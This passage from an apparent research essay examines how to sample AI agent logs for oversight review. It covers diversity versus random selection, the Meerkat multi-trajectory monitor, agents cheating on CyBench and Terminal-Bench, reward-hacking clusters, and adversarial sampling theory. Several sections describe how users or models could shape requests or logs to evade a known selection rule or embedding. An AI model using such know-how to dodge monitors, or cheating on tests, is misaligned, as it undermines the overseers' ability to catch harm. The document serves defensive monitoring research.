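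If a harmless action and a harmful one have the same summary, they are in almost the same place on the map. Once the tool has picked the harmless one, the harmful one's score is nearly zero, regardless of its weight. If the summary describes something routine in every group, such as moving files, the weight is low as well. This is an inference from the tool's design, and Zhong and colleagues did not test it.

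Developers could ask the summariser to keep the type of target but drop its name. At least one summary in the study already does this, describing an agent as having edited "a test file". Labels such as "credentials" or "a location outside the company" would separate more of the harms developers anticipate.

### Harm spread over several trajectories

A harmful plan can also be split across conversations, so that a reviewer who reads only one of them may see nothing wrong. In one conversation, a user might ask for a script that encrypts files and saves the key, and in another, for a web page that demands payment for that key.

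In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues (2026) built Meerkat, a system for finding such combinations. It embeds the trajectories, arranges them in a hierarchy of clusters, and gives both to a language-model agent along with a safety rule in plain English. The agent inspects suspicious clusters, compares trajectories, and scores each trajectory by how likely it is to belong to a set that breaks the rule. Its instructions describe clusters as aids to navigation rather than proof.

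Meerkat groups related requests into clusters so that its agent can read them side by side, whereas a rule that picks one item per cluster might show a reviewer only the request for the encryption script. Meerkat's agent may still skip a cluster that looks harmless.

Stein and colleagues tested Meerkat on pools of 120 or 600 requests. In each pool, six requests were parts of one harmful plan. They compared Meerkat with an agent that searched without its structure, a monitor that scored each trajectory separately, and a Bayesian monitor that combined individual scores into an estimate of how much misuse the pool contained. The table gives *average precision*, which is 1 when the six parts are ranked first. A random ranking would score about 0.05 in the smaller pools and 0.01 in the larger ones.

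| Pool | Model | Meerkat | Plain agent | Separate scores | Bayesian monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, 120 | Qwen3.5 | 0.837 | 0.632 | 0.125 | 0.243 |
| Cyberattacks, 120 | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.445 | 0.842 | 0.199 | 0.332 |
| Cyberattacks, 600 | Qwen3.5 | 0.098 | 0.456 | 0.011 | 0.081 |
| Cyberattacks, 600 | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.297 | 0.136 | Not reported | 0.053 |
| Biology, 120 | Qwen3.5 | 0.593 | 0.572 | 0.054 | 0.176 |
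| Biology, 120 | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.100 | 0.050 | Not reported | 0.246 |
| Biology, 600 | Qwen3.5 | 0.142 | 0.138 | 0.012 | 0.040 |
| Biology, 600 | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.015 | 0.010 | Not reported | 0.020 |

Meerkat beat separate scoring in every row with figures for both, often by a wide margin. Its advantage over the plain agent was much less consistent. The plain agent did far better in two rows, and the results were almost equal in two others, although Stein and colleagues write that Meerkat outperformed naive agents in all settings. Performance also dropped sharply in the larger pools, which are still small compared with what a company's agents produce.

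Stein and colleagues ran the Bayesian monitor with and without the clusters, which makes it a cleaner test of them. Information about each trajectory's cluster, such as how alike its members were and how suspicious they looked, raised the monitor's AUROC by 0.10 to 0.20 in all four settings. In the large cyberattack pools, it rose from 0.541 to 0.745. The parts of one plan tend to share a subject, so they form small, coherent groups, but an attacker who knows the method can scatter them across clusters.

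The agent's search is also unreliable from one attempt to the next, so a single search that finds nothing is weak evidence that there is nothing to find. Stein and colleagues ran Meerkat with GPT-5.4 on one of the large cyberattack pools, ten times at each of four levels of reasoning effort. One of the ten runs at the lowest level ranked the harmful requests better than chance, compared with five at the highest level, which used 13 times as many reasoning tokens.

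Meerkat adds less when the evidence fits in one trajectory. In a test of covert sabotage by agents that operate computers, its average precision was 0.86, against 0.84 for scoring each trajectory separately. On ImpossibleBench pools of 100 runs, separate scoring with Qwen3.5 perfectly distinguished pools that contained cheating from clean ones, while Meerkat scored 0.962.

### Cheating in public benchmark logs

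Stein and colleagues also searched public logs in which nobody had labelled the cheating. In the top-ranked entry on the public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the software around the model loaded an extra file of instructions before each task. They concluded that the file gave away the answer for two tasks, and they confirmed nine trajectories that used it. Of the entry's 364 successful trajectories, 110 mentioned the file or "project guidelines", though many of these files seem to have held only ordinary advice. Replacing the results of all runs that mentioned the file with the same model's results from another entry would lower the score from 81.8% to 71.7% and the entry's rank from first to fourteenth.

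One of the two tasks required the agent to work out a network of causes from data. In all five successful runs, the agent wrote down the correct network without analysing the data. Near-duplicate removal might have kept only one of these runs. A careful reviewer could still have noticed that the analysis was missing from that run, but not that it was missing from all five.

The choice of language model mattered here too. Claude Opus 4.6 found both cases and raised one false alarm, GPT-5.4 found one case and raised three false alarms, and GPT-5.4-mini found neither case and raised four false alarms.

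On CyBench, a set of hacking puzzles, the search covered 464 successful trajectories and found cheating in 16 (3.4%), usually because the agent looked up a published solution. The paper describes this as about four times as many as earlier audits found, but those audits examined different runs, so the comparison does not show that Meerkat is four times as sensitive. An appendix counts 36 trajectories with such lookups, which matches the sum of these 16, 11 runs in which the cheating failed, and 9 legitimate runs that the system had misclassified. Nobody has labelled all 464 trajectories, so the number of cheats that Meerkat missed is unknown.

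### Selecting by signs of trouble

Chen and colleagues' software looks for signs of trouble or success within each run, rather than ranking runs by similarity to one another. The signs include a user rephrasing a request, asking for a human or saying thank you, and an agent repeating itself, making a failed tool call or getting stuck in a loop. Simple rules detect these signs without a language model. Some of the rules compare the wording of nearby messages, but none compares one run with another.

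The test used logs of AI customer-service agents helping simulated customers of an airline and a shop. Three annotators judged 100 runs from each sampling method without knowing which method had chosen each run.

| Sampling method | Informative runs | Among runs where the agent failed | Among runs where it succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of trouble or success | 82% | 96.2% | 66.7% |
| At least 10 user messages | 74% | 84.3% | 50.0% |
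| Uniform random | 54% | 75.7% | 41.3% |

The rules clearly beat random sampling. Their overall lead over the length filter could be due to chance (p = 0.232), but much of the filter's result came from choosing more failed runs. When Chen and colleagues adjusted every sample to the same mix of successes and failures, the rules scored 77.6%, the length filter 62.7% and random sampling 54.0%.

An informative run, meaning one from which a developer could learn something, is not necessarily dangerous and could even be particularly good. An awkward conversation about a refund might count, while a quiet data leak might not enter the sample. In the earlier example, the agent that copies customer records to a public website makes no failed calls, does not loop and leaves its user satisfied. Although their rules avoid the blind spots of a similarity metric, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the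 rules will not surface runs that are fluent and unremarkable but factually wrong.

### Clusters learned with and without labels

Developers can also use labelled examples of misbehaviour to decide which differences a metric should count. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) compared clusters learned with and without labels of cheating. They studied a version of the language model GPT-OSS-20B that had learned to cheat on coding tests during further training.

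Ustaomeroglu and Qu clustered the model's internal states as it wrote each token, rather than the text of its logs. An encoder compressed each state into 128 numbers. They trained one encoder without labels, one with labels marking passages of cheating, and one with labels that also named the type of cheat. Another language model had written the training examples, so training the encoders did not require catching the model cheating, but someone had to anticipate the kinds of cheating.

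They then sorted the states into 64 clusters and merged those into 12 groups. They called a group a cheating group if most of its labelled tokens in a separate set of responses were marked as cheating. The table shows how well the cheating groups matched the labels on 553 new responses.

| Labels used to train the encoder | Cheating as a share of labelled tokens in the cheating groups | Share of all cheating tokens in those groups |
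|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Cheating | 81.1% | 98.5% |
| Cheating and its type | 87.1% | 96.9% |

The clusters learned without labels captured most of the cheating, so labels are not always necessary to separate it from ordinary work. But Ustaomeroglu and Qu needed labels to know which clusters to look at, and a reviewer without them would have had to inspect all 12. These clusters were also less pure, and one mixed plans to cheat with legitimate checks of the output format. In two example responses, the code that carried out a shortcut fell into a cluster for ordinary final answers, which is a case of merging.

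Labels reduced the mixing, and labels that named the type of cheat put two kinds in separate groups. The experiment does not show whether these labels would help with other kinds of harm or make the clusters less sensitive to them. Cheating occurred in 278 of the 553 responses, so the results provide little evidence about rare behaviour. The method also requires access to the model's internal states, which a reviewer with only the logs would lack.

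### Typical runs and unusual runs

A selection rule's purpose matters as well as its metric. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* uses embeddings of past trajectories to choose a small set of coding tasks that predicts an agent's success rate on the full benchmark. The method first groups tasks by how often the agent solved them before. Within each group, it then picks the tasks with the most typical trajectories, the tasks whose trajectories are farthest apart, or a mixture.

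The table shows how the average prediction error changed compared with random picks from the same groups. Negative numbers mean a smaller error.

| Picks within each group | New models, 5% of tasks | New models, 10% | New agent software, 5% | New agent software, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most typical | −8.4% | −11.4% | −5.7% | −3.1% |
| Farthest apart | −2.3% | +1.4% | −2.8% | +3.1% |
| 90% typical, 10% farthest apart | −7.4% | −8.6% | −6.6% | −2.6% |

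Typical picks did well because the aim was to estimate an average. They also protected against unlucky draws. In one random selection of 12 tasks, a model solved all 12, although it solved only 43% of the full set. The typical picks from the same groups gave an estimate of 42%.

A review team that reused this rule would be least likely to read unusual runs. The study warns that picking typical runs may miss new failure modes after a change of agent software, and suggests the mixture for that case. With a budget of 100 reviews, the mixture would leave ten for unusual runs, and harmless oddities could easily fill all ten.

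The same study is relevant to the coverage guarantees' assumption that runs close together are about equally harmful. Replacing the groups based on past success with clusters of similar behaviour raised the prediction error at 10% of tasks by 15.7% for new models and 9.0% for new agent software. The study attributes this to the clusters mixing easy tasks with hard ones, since agents can behave alike on tasks with different success rates. This is partly by design, because the pipeline deletes words that reveal whether a run succeeded. But the log of a harmful run may contain no such words even before this deletion.

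## Experiments in data labelling and software testing

Researchers in the older fields of data labelling and software testing have compared diversity-based selection with random choice for longer, and on more data, than researchers in oversight have. In data labelling, software chooses which examples people should label to train a model. In software testing, it chooses which inputs or settings to try in the hope of making a program fail. In both fields, as in oversight, there are too many candidates for people to work through.

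Results on finding failures are more relevant to oversight than results on choosing training data. Training data is chosen to raise a model's average accuracy, so an example with a wrong label wastes part of the budget, whereas a reviewer looking for errors wants to find that example. Software testing also differs from oversight, because testers usually choose inputs before running the program and can tell when a test has failed, while reviewers choose among finished logs and have to recognise the harm themselves.

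### Collective outliers

In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) studied active learning for models that answer questions about photographs. They tried eight selection methods, including three versions of core-set selection, with five models on four datasets of up to 900,000 questions, though core-set selection was too slow to run with one of the models. Overall, no method beat random choice, and some did worse.

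Karamcheti and colleagues traced the problem to *collective outliers*, groups of examples that may look ordinary one at a time but together differ from the rest of the data. In this case, the outliers were questions the models could not learn to answer. Some required outside knowledge, such as what a symbol on a blanket means, and others were too vague to have one right answer, such as "What is on the shelf?" To find these questions, the researchers recorded a model's confidence in the correct answer throughout training. The selection methods tended to choose questions on which confidence stayed low. Active learning improved as the researchers removed more of these questions from the pool.

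This explanation is best supported for methods that choose the examples a model is least sure about. Snijders, Kiela and Margatina (2023), in *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference*, found a similar problem with text. After they removed the hardest examples, one uncertainty-based method's accuracy on text from a new source rose from 75.6% to 77.8%, while a diversity-based method's fell from 76.6% to 74.6%. Both changes are about as large as the variation between repeated runs. The diversity-based method was also designed to match the pool rather than spread out across it, so its result is weak evidence about farthest-point sampling.

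In agent logs, fifty runs that exploit the same flaw could form a collective outlier, but so could fifty runs in which a broken tool returned garbled text. A rule that favours such groups might lead overseers to the exploit, or it might use up their reviews on the broken tool.

### Training on a fixed budget

Liu and Han (2026), in *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, compared 11 ways of choosing training images, including two forms of random choice. Most earlier studies gave every method the same number of images. Liu and Han also gave every method the same total time, including the time spent choosing images, and let each one use its best tested combination of subset size and training length. In all 16 of these comparisons, eight on each of two datasets, the winner was either a form of random sampling or training on all the data. It beat the best alternative that fit within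 the time limit by 0.2 to 7.1 percentage points. But when Liu and Han varied each time estimate at random by up to 10%, another method won at least one comparison in 17% of trials on one dataset and 9% on the other.

Computing time matters less in oversight, where people's reading time is usually scarcer. But farthest-point sampling also did poorly when every method chose the same number of images. On the Tiny ImageNet dataset, its average rank among the 11 methods was 7.1, compared with 3.6 for random choice. *Herding*, which picks images whose average features match those of the whole pool, did best, with an average rank of 1.6.

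A widely used version of herding had a bug: at each step, it picked the image farthest from its target instead of the nearest. Fixing the bug raised accuracy from 66.4% to 72.2% when the model trained on 10% of the CIFAR-10 images.

Liu and Han also measured how typical the chosen images were. When farthest-point sampling chose 5% of ImageNet, 48% of the chosen images were beyond the 80th percentile of distance from the centre of their class, compared with the 20% expected from random selection. On average, images in that outer fifth were therefore 2.4 times as likely to be chosen as under random selection, and the other images were 0.65 times as likely. This is consistent with Equilbey's finding that farthest-point sampling uses labels on isolated images. This tendency would help a reviewer if harmful runs were unusual under the metric, but not if the metric placed them among routine runs,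 as it did with the leak of customer records in the earlier calculations.

### Where spreading out helped

Farthest-point sampling did better in some of the tests that Hindel, Ramtoula and colleagues (2026) ran in *Diversity Without Labels*. They described each image with up to three numbers, based on how unusual it looked to an existing vision model. They then selected images either by farthest-point sampling or by a rule that makes the selection match the distribution of the whole pool. The table gives the scores of models trained on the selected images (higher is better).

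| Data and share selected | Random | Farthest-point sampling | Matching the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (street scenes), 10% | 65.3 | 67.4 | 67.0 |
| PascalVOC (everyday objects), 10% | 55.6 | 57.6 | 59.2 |
| PascalVOC, 30% | 74.8 | 74.0 | 75.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (small images), 10% | 80.9 | 80.6 | 82.4 |
| Driving, images only, 50% | 78.9 | 78.6 | 78.2 |
| Driving, images and vehicle motion, 50% | 78.9 | 80.0 | 78.9 |

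When 10% of Cityscapes was selected for labelling, farthest-point sampling did best among the methods that needed no labels, although a method that used labels for the full dataset reached 69.9. Hard examples in Cityscapes tended to be unusual, so favouring unusual images helped. In PascalVOC, the hard examples were mostly typical images. Hindel and colleagues attribute the weaker result there to outliers, though farthest-point sampling still beat random choice at 10%.

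The driving results depended on what information the distance included. With images alone, farthest-point sampling was slightly worse than random choice at 50% of the data. Adding the vehicle's speed, acceleration and heading made it better, with a score close to the 80.5 that a model reached with all the data. But at 10%, adding them lowered the score from 67.0 to 65.4, about the same as random choice. Information that seems relevant can therefore make a selection worse, and a developer would need test results to know whether it had helped or hurt.

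### Testing every configuration

In *Test them all, is it worth it?*, Halin, Nuttinck and colleagues (2017) tested all of the roughly 26,000 configurations of JHipster, a tool that generates web applications from options such as the type of database. About 36% of the configurations failed, and six faults explained 99% of the failures, so they had a nearly complete list of faults against which to compare sampling methods. Five of the faults each came from a combination of two options, and the sixth came from a combination of four.

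*Dissimilarity sampling* searches for a set of configurations that share as few options as possible. The table compares it with random sampling, with results averaged over 100 samples of each size.

| Configurations tested | Share that failed, random | Share that failed, dissimilar | Faults found, random | Faults found, dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 35.7% | 39.5% | 2.18 | 2.14 |
| 12 | 35.7% | 41.0% | 2.70 | 2.82 |
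| 41 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 4.49 | 4.70 |
| 126 | 35.7% | 39.0% | 5.28 | 4.66 |
| 374 | 35.7% | 37.2% | 5.58 | 4.62 |

Dissimilarity sampling found more failing configurations at every sample size, and slightly more distinct faults in samples of 12 and 41 configurations. Halin and colleagues conclude that it is better for small samples, but its lead in distinct faults is less than two standard errors at both of those sizes. In samples of 126 and 374, it found fewer distinct faults, by about seven standard errors. Its samples of 374 found no more faults than its samples of 41.

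A reviewer who used the larger dissimilar samples would see more failures, but fewer kinds of failure, than one who used random samples. This may be because the distance metric counts all options equally, so a sample can be spread out and still lack the pair of options that causes a fault. Halin and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Covering combinations of options directly worked better. A sample of 41 configurations that included every possible pair of options exposed five of the six faults, and a sample of 126 that included every possible combination of three exposed all six. The 12 configurations that JHipster's developers regularly tested exposed none. A review team could similarly sample every combination of tool and type of target, such as "delete" with "shared folder", but someone would have to list the types in advance and the log would have to record them.

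### The same failures under different distances

In *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025) tested how the choice of distance metric affects the search for failures. They used 46 prompt templates, which are fixed instructions to a language model with gaps for a user's input. Each template came with a pool of inputs and known correct answers. They aimed to order the inputs so that the model's wrong answers would appear early.

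They adapted *adaptive random testing*, which draws some candidates at random at each step and picks the one farthest from everything already tried. Because the draw is random, a second round can choose different inputs, whereas plain farthest-point sampling from a fixed starting point would choose the same ones again.

One of the distances was *normalised compression distance*, which measures how much two texts repeat each other. If C(x) is the length of text x after compression, and xy is the two texts joined together, then

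NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

If y mostly repeats x, the two compressed together take up little more space than one of them compressed alone, and the distance is close to 0. The distance is close to 1 for texts with nothing in common.

Yoon and colleagues scored each order from 0 to 100, with higher scores for finding failures earlier. Random order scores about 50. Compression distance improved the score by an average of 7.2% (p = 0.007) and beat random order on 29 of the 46 templates. Neither embeddings nor 2-grams (pairs of neighbouring symbols or words) gave a statistically significant improvement. The averages hide large differences, as four contrasting tasks show:

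| Task | Random | Compression distance | 2-grams | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following directions | 48.3 | 82.6 | 67.3 | 48.7 |
| Counting objects | 50.6 | 60.3 | 51.7 | 26.1 |
| Sorting descriptions into categories | 50.1 | 51.9 | 54.9 | 66.6 |
| Judging whether one text implies another | 53.1 | 43.6 | 45.5 | 48.6 |

Each row uses the same pool and model, and only the distance changes, except in the random baseline. On the counting task, ordering inputs by embedding distance put the failures much later than random order did. Another compression-based method, which selects a varied set as a whole instead of adding one input at a time, scored 80.8 on the same task. Yoon and colleagues suggest that some tasks depend on the form of the input and others on its meaning. They hope future software will predict which distance suits a task. For oversight, such a prediction would have to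 work for harms nobody has seen yet.

They also tried ignoring failed inputs when measuring distance, so that being close to a known failure no longer counted against an input. With compression distance, this improved the result on 32 of the 46 templates, by about 1% on average. The gain is small, but it suggests that avoiding everything similar to a known failure is a mistake when failures cluster.

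### Following up on known failures

Nguyen and Nguyen (2023), in *Efficient Failure Pattern Identification of Predictive Algorithms*, made much greater use of known failures. They tested selection methods on 15 collections of about 6,000 images, each with a fixed classifier that mislabelled 9% to 26% of its images. The methods sent 25 images at a time to simulated annotators, who revealed which ones the classifier had got wrong. The methods aimed to find *failure patterns*, groups of at least ten linked errors. Two errors were linked if each was among the other's nearest neighbours. In one collection, the patterns included photographs taken at an angle and photographs with dark backgrounds.

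Their directed sampler uses the labels collected so far to estimate how likely each remaining image is to be an error, and combines this estimate with a preference for variety. Once it has confirmed a pattern, it lowers its estimates for nearby images and searches elsewhere. The table gives averages over the 15 collections.

| Selection method | Share of images labelled before the first pattern | Patterns found after labelling 10% | Patterns found after labelling 20% |
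|---|---|---|---|
| Directed sampler, no weight on variety | 11% | 24% | 33% |
| Directed sampler, 25% weight on variety | 11% | 17% | 28% |
| Uniform random | 33% | 1% | 6% |
| Variety only | 36% | 0% | 7% |
| Core-set selection | 44% | 0% | 2% |

To confirm the first pattern, annotators had to label about a third more images with core-set selection than with random choice, and four times as many as with the directed sampler. But the definition of a pattern puts any method that spreads out its selections at a disadvantage. After finding one error, a method must find at least nine others linked to it, and core-set selection is designed to avoid close neighbours. A reviewer might recognise a serious problem from a single example. Finding a first error was easy in these collections, since more than 90% of random batches of 25 images would contain at least one, even with the most accurate classifier.

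The patterns also depend on the same image features that the selection methods use to measure distance. Errors that share a cause but lie far apart under those features do not count as a pattern, so the study cannot show whether any method misses them.

Some variety still helped. In one collection, the directed sampler with no weight on variety found many errors but few of the patterns, because it kept sampling the same areas. Versions with some weight on variety found every pattern after labelling about 40% of the images. A review team could likewise split its budget between runs similar to a confirmed problem and runs from other areas.

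### Choosing which comparisons to ask for

In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person compares two short clips of an agent's behaviour, and the agent learns its goal from the answers. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) compared ways of choosing the clips. On a task in which a simulated four-legged robot learns to walk, farthest-point sampling did no better than random choice and was slower. The robot learned best when the software asked about the pairs whose answers it was least able to predict. This evidence comes from only one task, with ten runs per method and simulated teachers instead of people.

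*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a similar method, which asked about pairs on which several models disagreed, and reports that selecting by uncertainty in this way made performance worse in some tasks. A newer method, *UBP2* (2026), ranks pairs by a combination of predicted preference and uncertainty, with no term for diversity.

In oversight, this approach would need a model that predicts how a reviewer would judge each run. It could find a harmful run that a similarity metric scores as close to routine runs, if the model's prediction for that run was uncertain. If the model predicted with high confidence that a harmful run was safe, the approach would miss it.

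### When diversity helps

Differences in group size explain part of this mixed record. Suppose the metric sorts the 6,390 runs from the earlier example into 400 groups of near-duplicates, and a diversity rule picks one run from each of 100 groups, with every group equally likely. A harmful group then has a 25% chance of review, whatever its size. Under uniform sampling of 100 runs, the chance rises with group size and reaches 25% at about 18 runs. The diversity rule is therefore better at finding harmful groups with fewer than about 18 runs and worse at finding larger ones.

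Outliers reduce this advantage. If the pool contained 1,000 more groups, each a single harmless but unusual run, every group's chance would fall to about 7%, and the rule would be better only for harmful groups of five runs or fewer. A larger budget helps in this calculation, since a team that could read 400 runs would see all of the original 400 groups.

But the calculation assumes that the metric puts the harmful runs in a group of their own. In JHipster, each fault depended on a few options among many, so a faulty configuration could closely resemble a working one. Each of the six faults affected at least 0.5% of configurations, which was enough for large random samples to find most of them. Random sampling therefore had the advantage there when the budget was larger.

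Selecting for diversity has given mixed results on video, although it should help when data contains many duplicates, because random choice picks so many of them. Hindel and colleagues selected frames from driving videos, in which neighbouring frames are almost identical. On one dataset, farthest-point sampling scored higher than random choice when it selected 1% of the frames (38.9 against 36.8) but lower at 10% (49.5 against 51.2). On another, it scored slightly lower even at 1%. Taking frames at regular intervals on the first dataset scored about the same as farthest-point sampling at 1% (38.7) and higher than both methods at 10% (53.1). A review team could do the same with runs sorted by time, which would avoid reading many similar runs from the same hour. Choosing the starting point at random would give every run an equal chance of review, with no need for a metric.

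Whether failures cluster matters at least as much. When many failures resemble one another, random selection soon finds one, which probably explains why choosing by distance alone did worse than random order in the Hodoscope tests. Once one failure is found, reading its neighbours can reveal the rest. Choosing items that are far apart could still have a large advantage for finding a failure that occurs only once, but none of these failure-finding studies tested that case directly. The rarest of JHipster's six faults affected 128 configurations, and Nguyen and Nguyen did not count groups of fewer than ten errors.

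## Behaviour that adapts to the selection rule

The tests described so far used pools of items that stayed the same whatever the selection rule picked. Logs from a working system may change depending on which items are selected, because what reviewers read can influence what people and models do next.

An outside user might learn the rule and shape harmful requests so that they aren't selected. Stein and colleagues stress-tested Meerkat, their clustering-based search system, and found that an attacker who knew its embedding model could cut its average precision from 0.10 to 0.01 on 10 cases.

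A model might also learn about the rule, perhaps from published descriptions in its training data, and adjust its logs. This is an argument about what capable models could do, not an observation.

Training can unintentionally have a similar effect. If developers correct only the misbehaviour that reviewers see, they leave the rest in place and may encourage it. This argument is also theoretical, but Google has observed something similar in models' written reasoning, as described below.

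### The sampling game

Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*, studied how well random sampling copes with data that react to it. They describe a game between a sampler and an adversary. Each round has three steps:

1. The adversary submits an item, having seen all the earlier items and the current sample.
2. The sampler decides at random whether to keep the item, and may drop an older one to make room.
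3. The adversary sees the new sample and prepares the next item.

The adversary tries to make the final sample unrepresentative. It knows the sampling method and has unlimited computing power, but cannot predict the next random draw.

To define "representative", Ben-Eliezer and Yogev start with a collection of sets of items. In a review system, one set might be "runs that delete a file". Let d_R(X) be the fraction of all submitted items X that belong to set R, and d_R(S) the fraction of the sample S that does. The sample is representative to within ε if, for every set R in the collection,

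|d_R(X) − d_R(S)| ≤ ε

If ε is 0.1 and 30% of all runs delete a file, between 20% and 40% of the sampled runs must do so. The same tolerance applies to every other set.

When the data are fixed in advance, a random sample is representative with probability at least 1 − δ if its size is a constant times (d + ln(1/δ))/ε². Here d is the *VC dimension* (Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension) of the collection of sets. Dogariu and Yu (2023), in *Robust Streaming, Sampling, and a Perspective on Online Learning*, define it as the size of the largest group of items from which the sets can pick out every possible subgroup. For example, sets of the form "all numbers up to b" can pick out neither of the numbers 3 and 7, only 3, or both, but never only 7. Their VC dimension is therefore 1, however many values b can take, so a modest sample is enough.

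That sample size can fail when an adversary chooses each item after seeing whether the sampler kept the last one. Suppose the adversary submits numbers between 0 and 1, starting with 0.5. Each later number is the midpoint of the remaining range, which lies above the last number if the sampler kept it and below if not. If the sampler rejects 0.5, keeps 0.25, rejects 0.375 and keeps 0.3125, both kept numbers are smaller than both rejected ones. However long this continues, a sampler that keeps each item with a fixed probability always ends up with the smallest numbers submitted. If it keeps 100 numbers out of 6,390, the range from 0 to the largest kept number contains the whole sample but only 1.6% of the data.

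Each number still has probability p of being selected. But the adversary arranged the numbers based on the sampler's choices, so the sample is misleading and no longer supports conclusions about the numbers that weren't selected.

### How large the sample must be

If the collection contains only one set, an adversary gains almost nothing by reacting. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev prove this by tracking the number of sampled items in the set divided by np, minus the number of submitted items in the set divided by n, where n is the total number of rounds. An item outside the set leaves this difference unchanged. An item inside it raises the difference by 1/(np) − 1/n with probability p, and lowers it by 1/n otherwise. The average change is

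p · (1/(np) − 1/n) − (1 − p) · 1/n = 0

The adversary is like a gambler who can choose when to bet but always gets fair odds. After many small, fair bets, the gambler rarely has much more or less money than at the start.

*Reservoir sampling* always holds k items once it has received that many. It keeps the first k, then accepts the i-th item with probability k/i and drops a random older one. For a single set, Ben-Eliezer and Yogev prove that k = 2 ln(2/δ)/ε² is enough against any adversary, which is within a constant factor of what fixed data require. For a collection of M sets, they divide the permitted chance of failure equally among the sets, which gives

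k ≥ 2 (ln M + ln(2/δ)) / ε²

The logarithm of the number of sets replaces the VC dimension. Suppose a review team wants to be 95% sure that it knows the share of runs in every set to within 10 percentage points, so δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1.

| Sets in the collection | Sample size that is enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | 738 |
| 1,000 | 2,120 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,501 |
| 4.3 billion (every threshold on a 32-bit similarity score) | 5,174 |

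Each thousandfold increase in the number of sets adds about 1,380 items to the sample, whatever the size of the pool. The last row covers sets such as "all runs whose similarity to routine work is at most b". Their VC dimension is only 1, but the formula gives a sample size equal to most of a pool of 6,390 runs. These sizes are sufficient, but a smaller sample may also be enough. If a team reads 100 runs, the formula guarantees that its estimate of the share of runs in a single set is within 27 percentage points of the true share.

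Some increase over the sample size needed for fixed data is unavoidable. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev also prove that, for some collections with a VC dimension of 1, reservoir sampling fails if k is below a constant times ln M / ln n. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, a July 2026 survey by Woodruff and Zhou, reports that later research found the *Littlestone dimension* determines the sample size more precisely.

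Dogariu and Yu define the Littlestone dimension using a tree of yes-or-no questions about whether particular items belong to an unknown set. Each question can depend on the earlier answers. The dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree in which every sequence of answers fits some set in the collection. For a million sets of the form "all numbers up to b", the dimension is 19, because each answer can halve the remaining possibilities. The Littlestone dimension is always at least the VC dimension. It is also at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of sets, because each sequence of answers needs a different set.

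Ben-Eliezer and Yogev regard the halving strategy as mostly theoretical, since each step adds a binary digit and ordinary data are not that precise. Against 6,390 items, the strategy needs numbers with up to 6,390 binary digits. Agent logs are long enough to hold such numbers, because a 2,000-token log with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can carry about 31,000 bits. But the strategy distorts only conclusions about sets that divide the data that finely, and most of a review team's questions are much coarser.

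A sample that is representative in this sense is also little help in finding rare harm. At a tolerance of 10 percentage points, a sample with no harmful runs can still count as representative of a pool in which 1% of runs are harmful. Reducing the tolerance to one point would require about 74,000 reviews.

A simpler guarantee is more useful when harm is rare. Suppose the software selects each run for review with probability p, using a new random draw after the run has finished. An adversary who submits m harmful runs has at most a (1 − p)^m chance that reviewers read none of them, however the adversary reacts to earlier reviews. If p is 100/6,390 and m is 64, this limit is 36%, the same as if the adversary did not react to reviews.

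### Hashes and other random summaries

MinHash and SimHash are *sketches*, small summaries that software computes using random numbers. Their accuracy formulas average over those random numbers, so the formulas hold only if nobody used knowledge of the numbers to choose the texts. Woodruff and Zhou survey what happens when the data depend on a sketch's earlier output.

One example is the *AMS sketch*, named after Alon, Matias and Szegedy, which estimates the sum of the squares of a list of counts. The software gives each count a random plus or minus sign, adds up the signed counts and squares the total. For the counts 3 and 4, the result is 49 if the signs agree and 1 if they differ. The average is 25, which is 3² + 4². But anyone who knew the signs could choose counts that make the estimate far too high or too low.

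In practice, the software averages t such results to reduce the error. Woodruff and Zhou prove that an adversary who sees only the estimates, and not the signs, can still push the estimates below half the true value with a probability of at least 90%. This takes a number of updates proportional to t, so a larger sketch delays the failure but does not prevent it.

The problem is worse when data can be deleted as well as added. For many basic statistics, a *linear sketch*, which stores only weighted sums of the data, must then be very large to withstand an adversary. Other designs can use less memory. One by Woodruff and Zhou estimates squared length accurately despite deletions and an adversary, with memory that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the data's size.

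These theorems do not directly cover MinHash or SimHash in review systems. But each SimHash bit is the sign of a randomly weighted sum, so its formula fails in the same way if the texts depend on the weights. An embedding model has less protection because its weights are fixed after training and it has no guarantee based on averaging over random draws.

### What randomness buys

Uniform sampling works even if everyone knows the method and sees the current sample, provided that nobody can predict the next draw. The strongest arrangement is to draw from a batch of logs only after it is complete. The draw then cannot affect the logs in that batch, so the smaller sample sizes for fixed data apply to it, although users and models may still change their behaviour in the next batch.

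Woodruff and Zhou describe the same principle for weighted core-sets. Methods that build them block by block remain reliable against an adversary if they use new random numbers after each block is complete. In *importance sampling*, items that matter more for a calculation get a higher chance of selection, and the software reweights the chosen items to compensate. They show that this can also withstand an adversary, though the proven sample sizes can be much larger than for fixed data.

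Random selection takes up review places, most of which go to ordinary runs when harm is rare. The random draw also has to happen before software removes near-duplicates, because the removed runs would otherwise have no chance of review.

Ben-Eliezer and Yogev point out that a deterministic method that works on all fixed data also works on data chosen in response to its selections. Farthest-point sampling from a fixed start is deterministic, so it keeps its covering-radius guarantee, but anyone who knows the rule and the pool can work out exactly which runs people will read.

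### What secrecy buys

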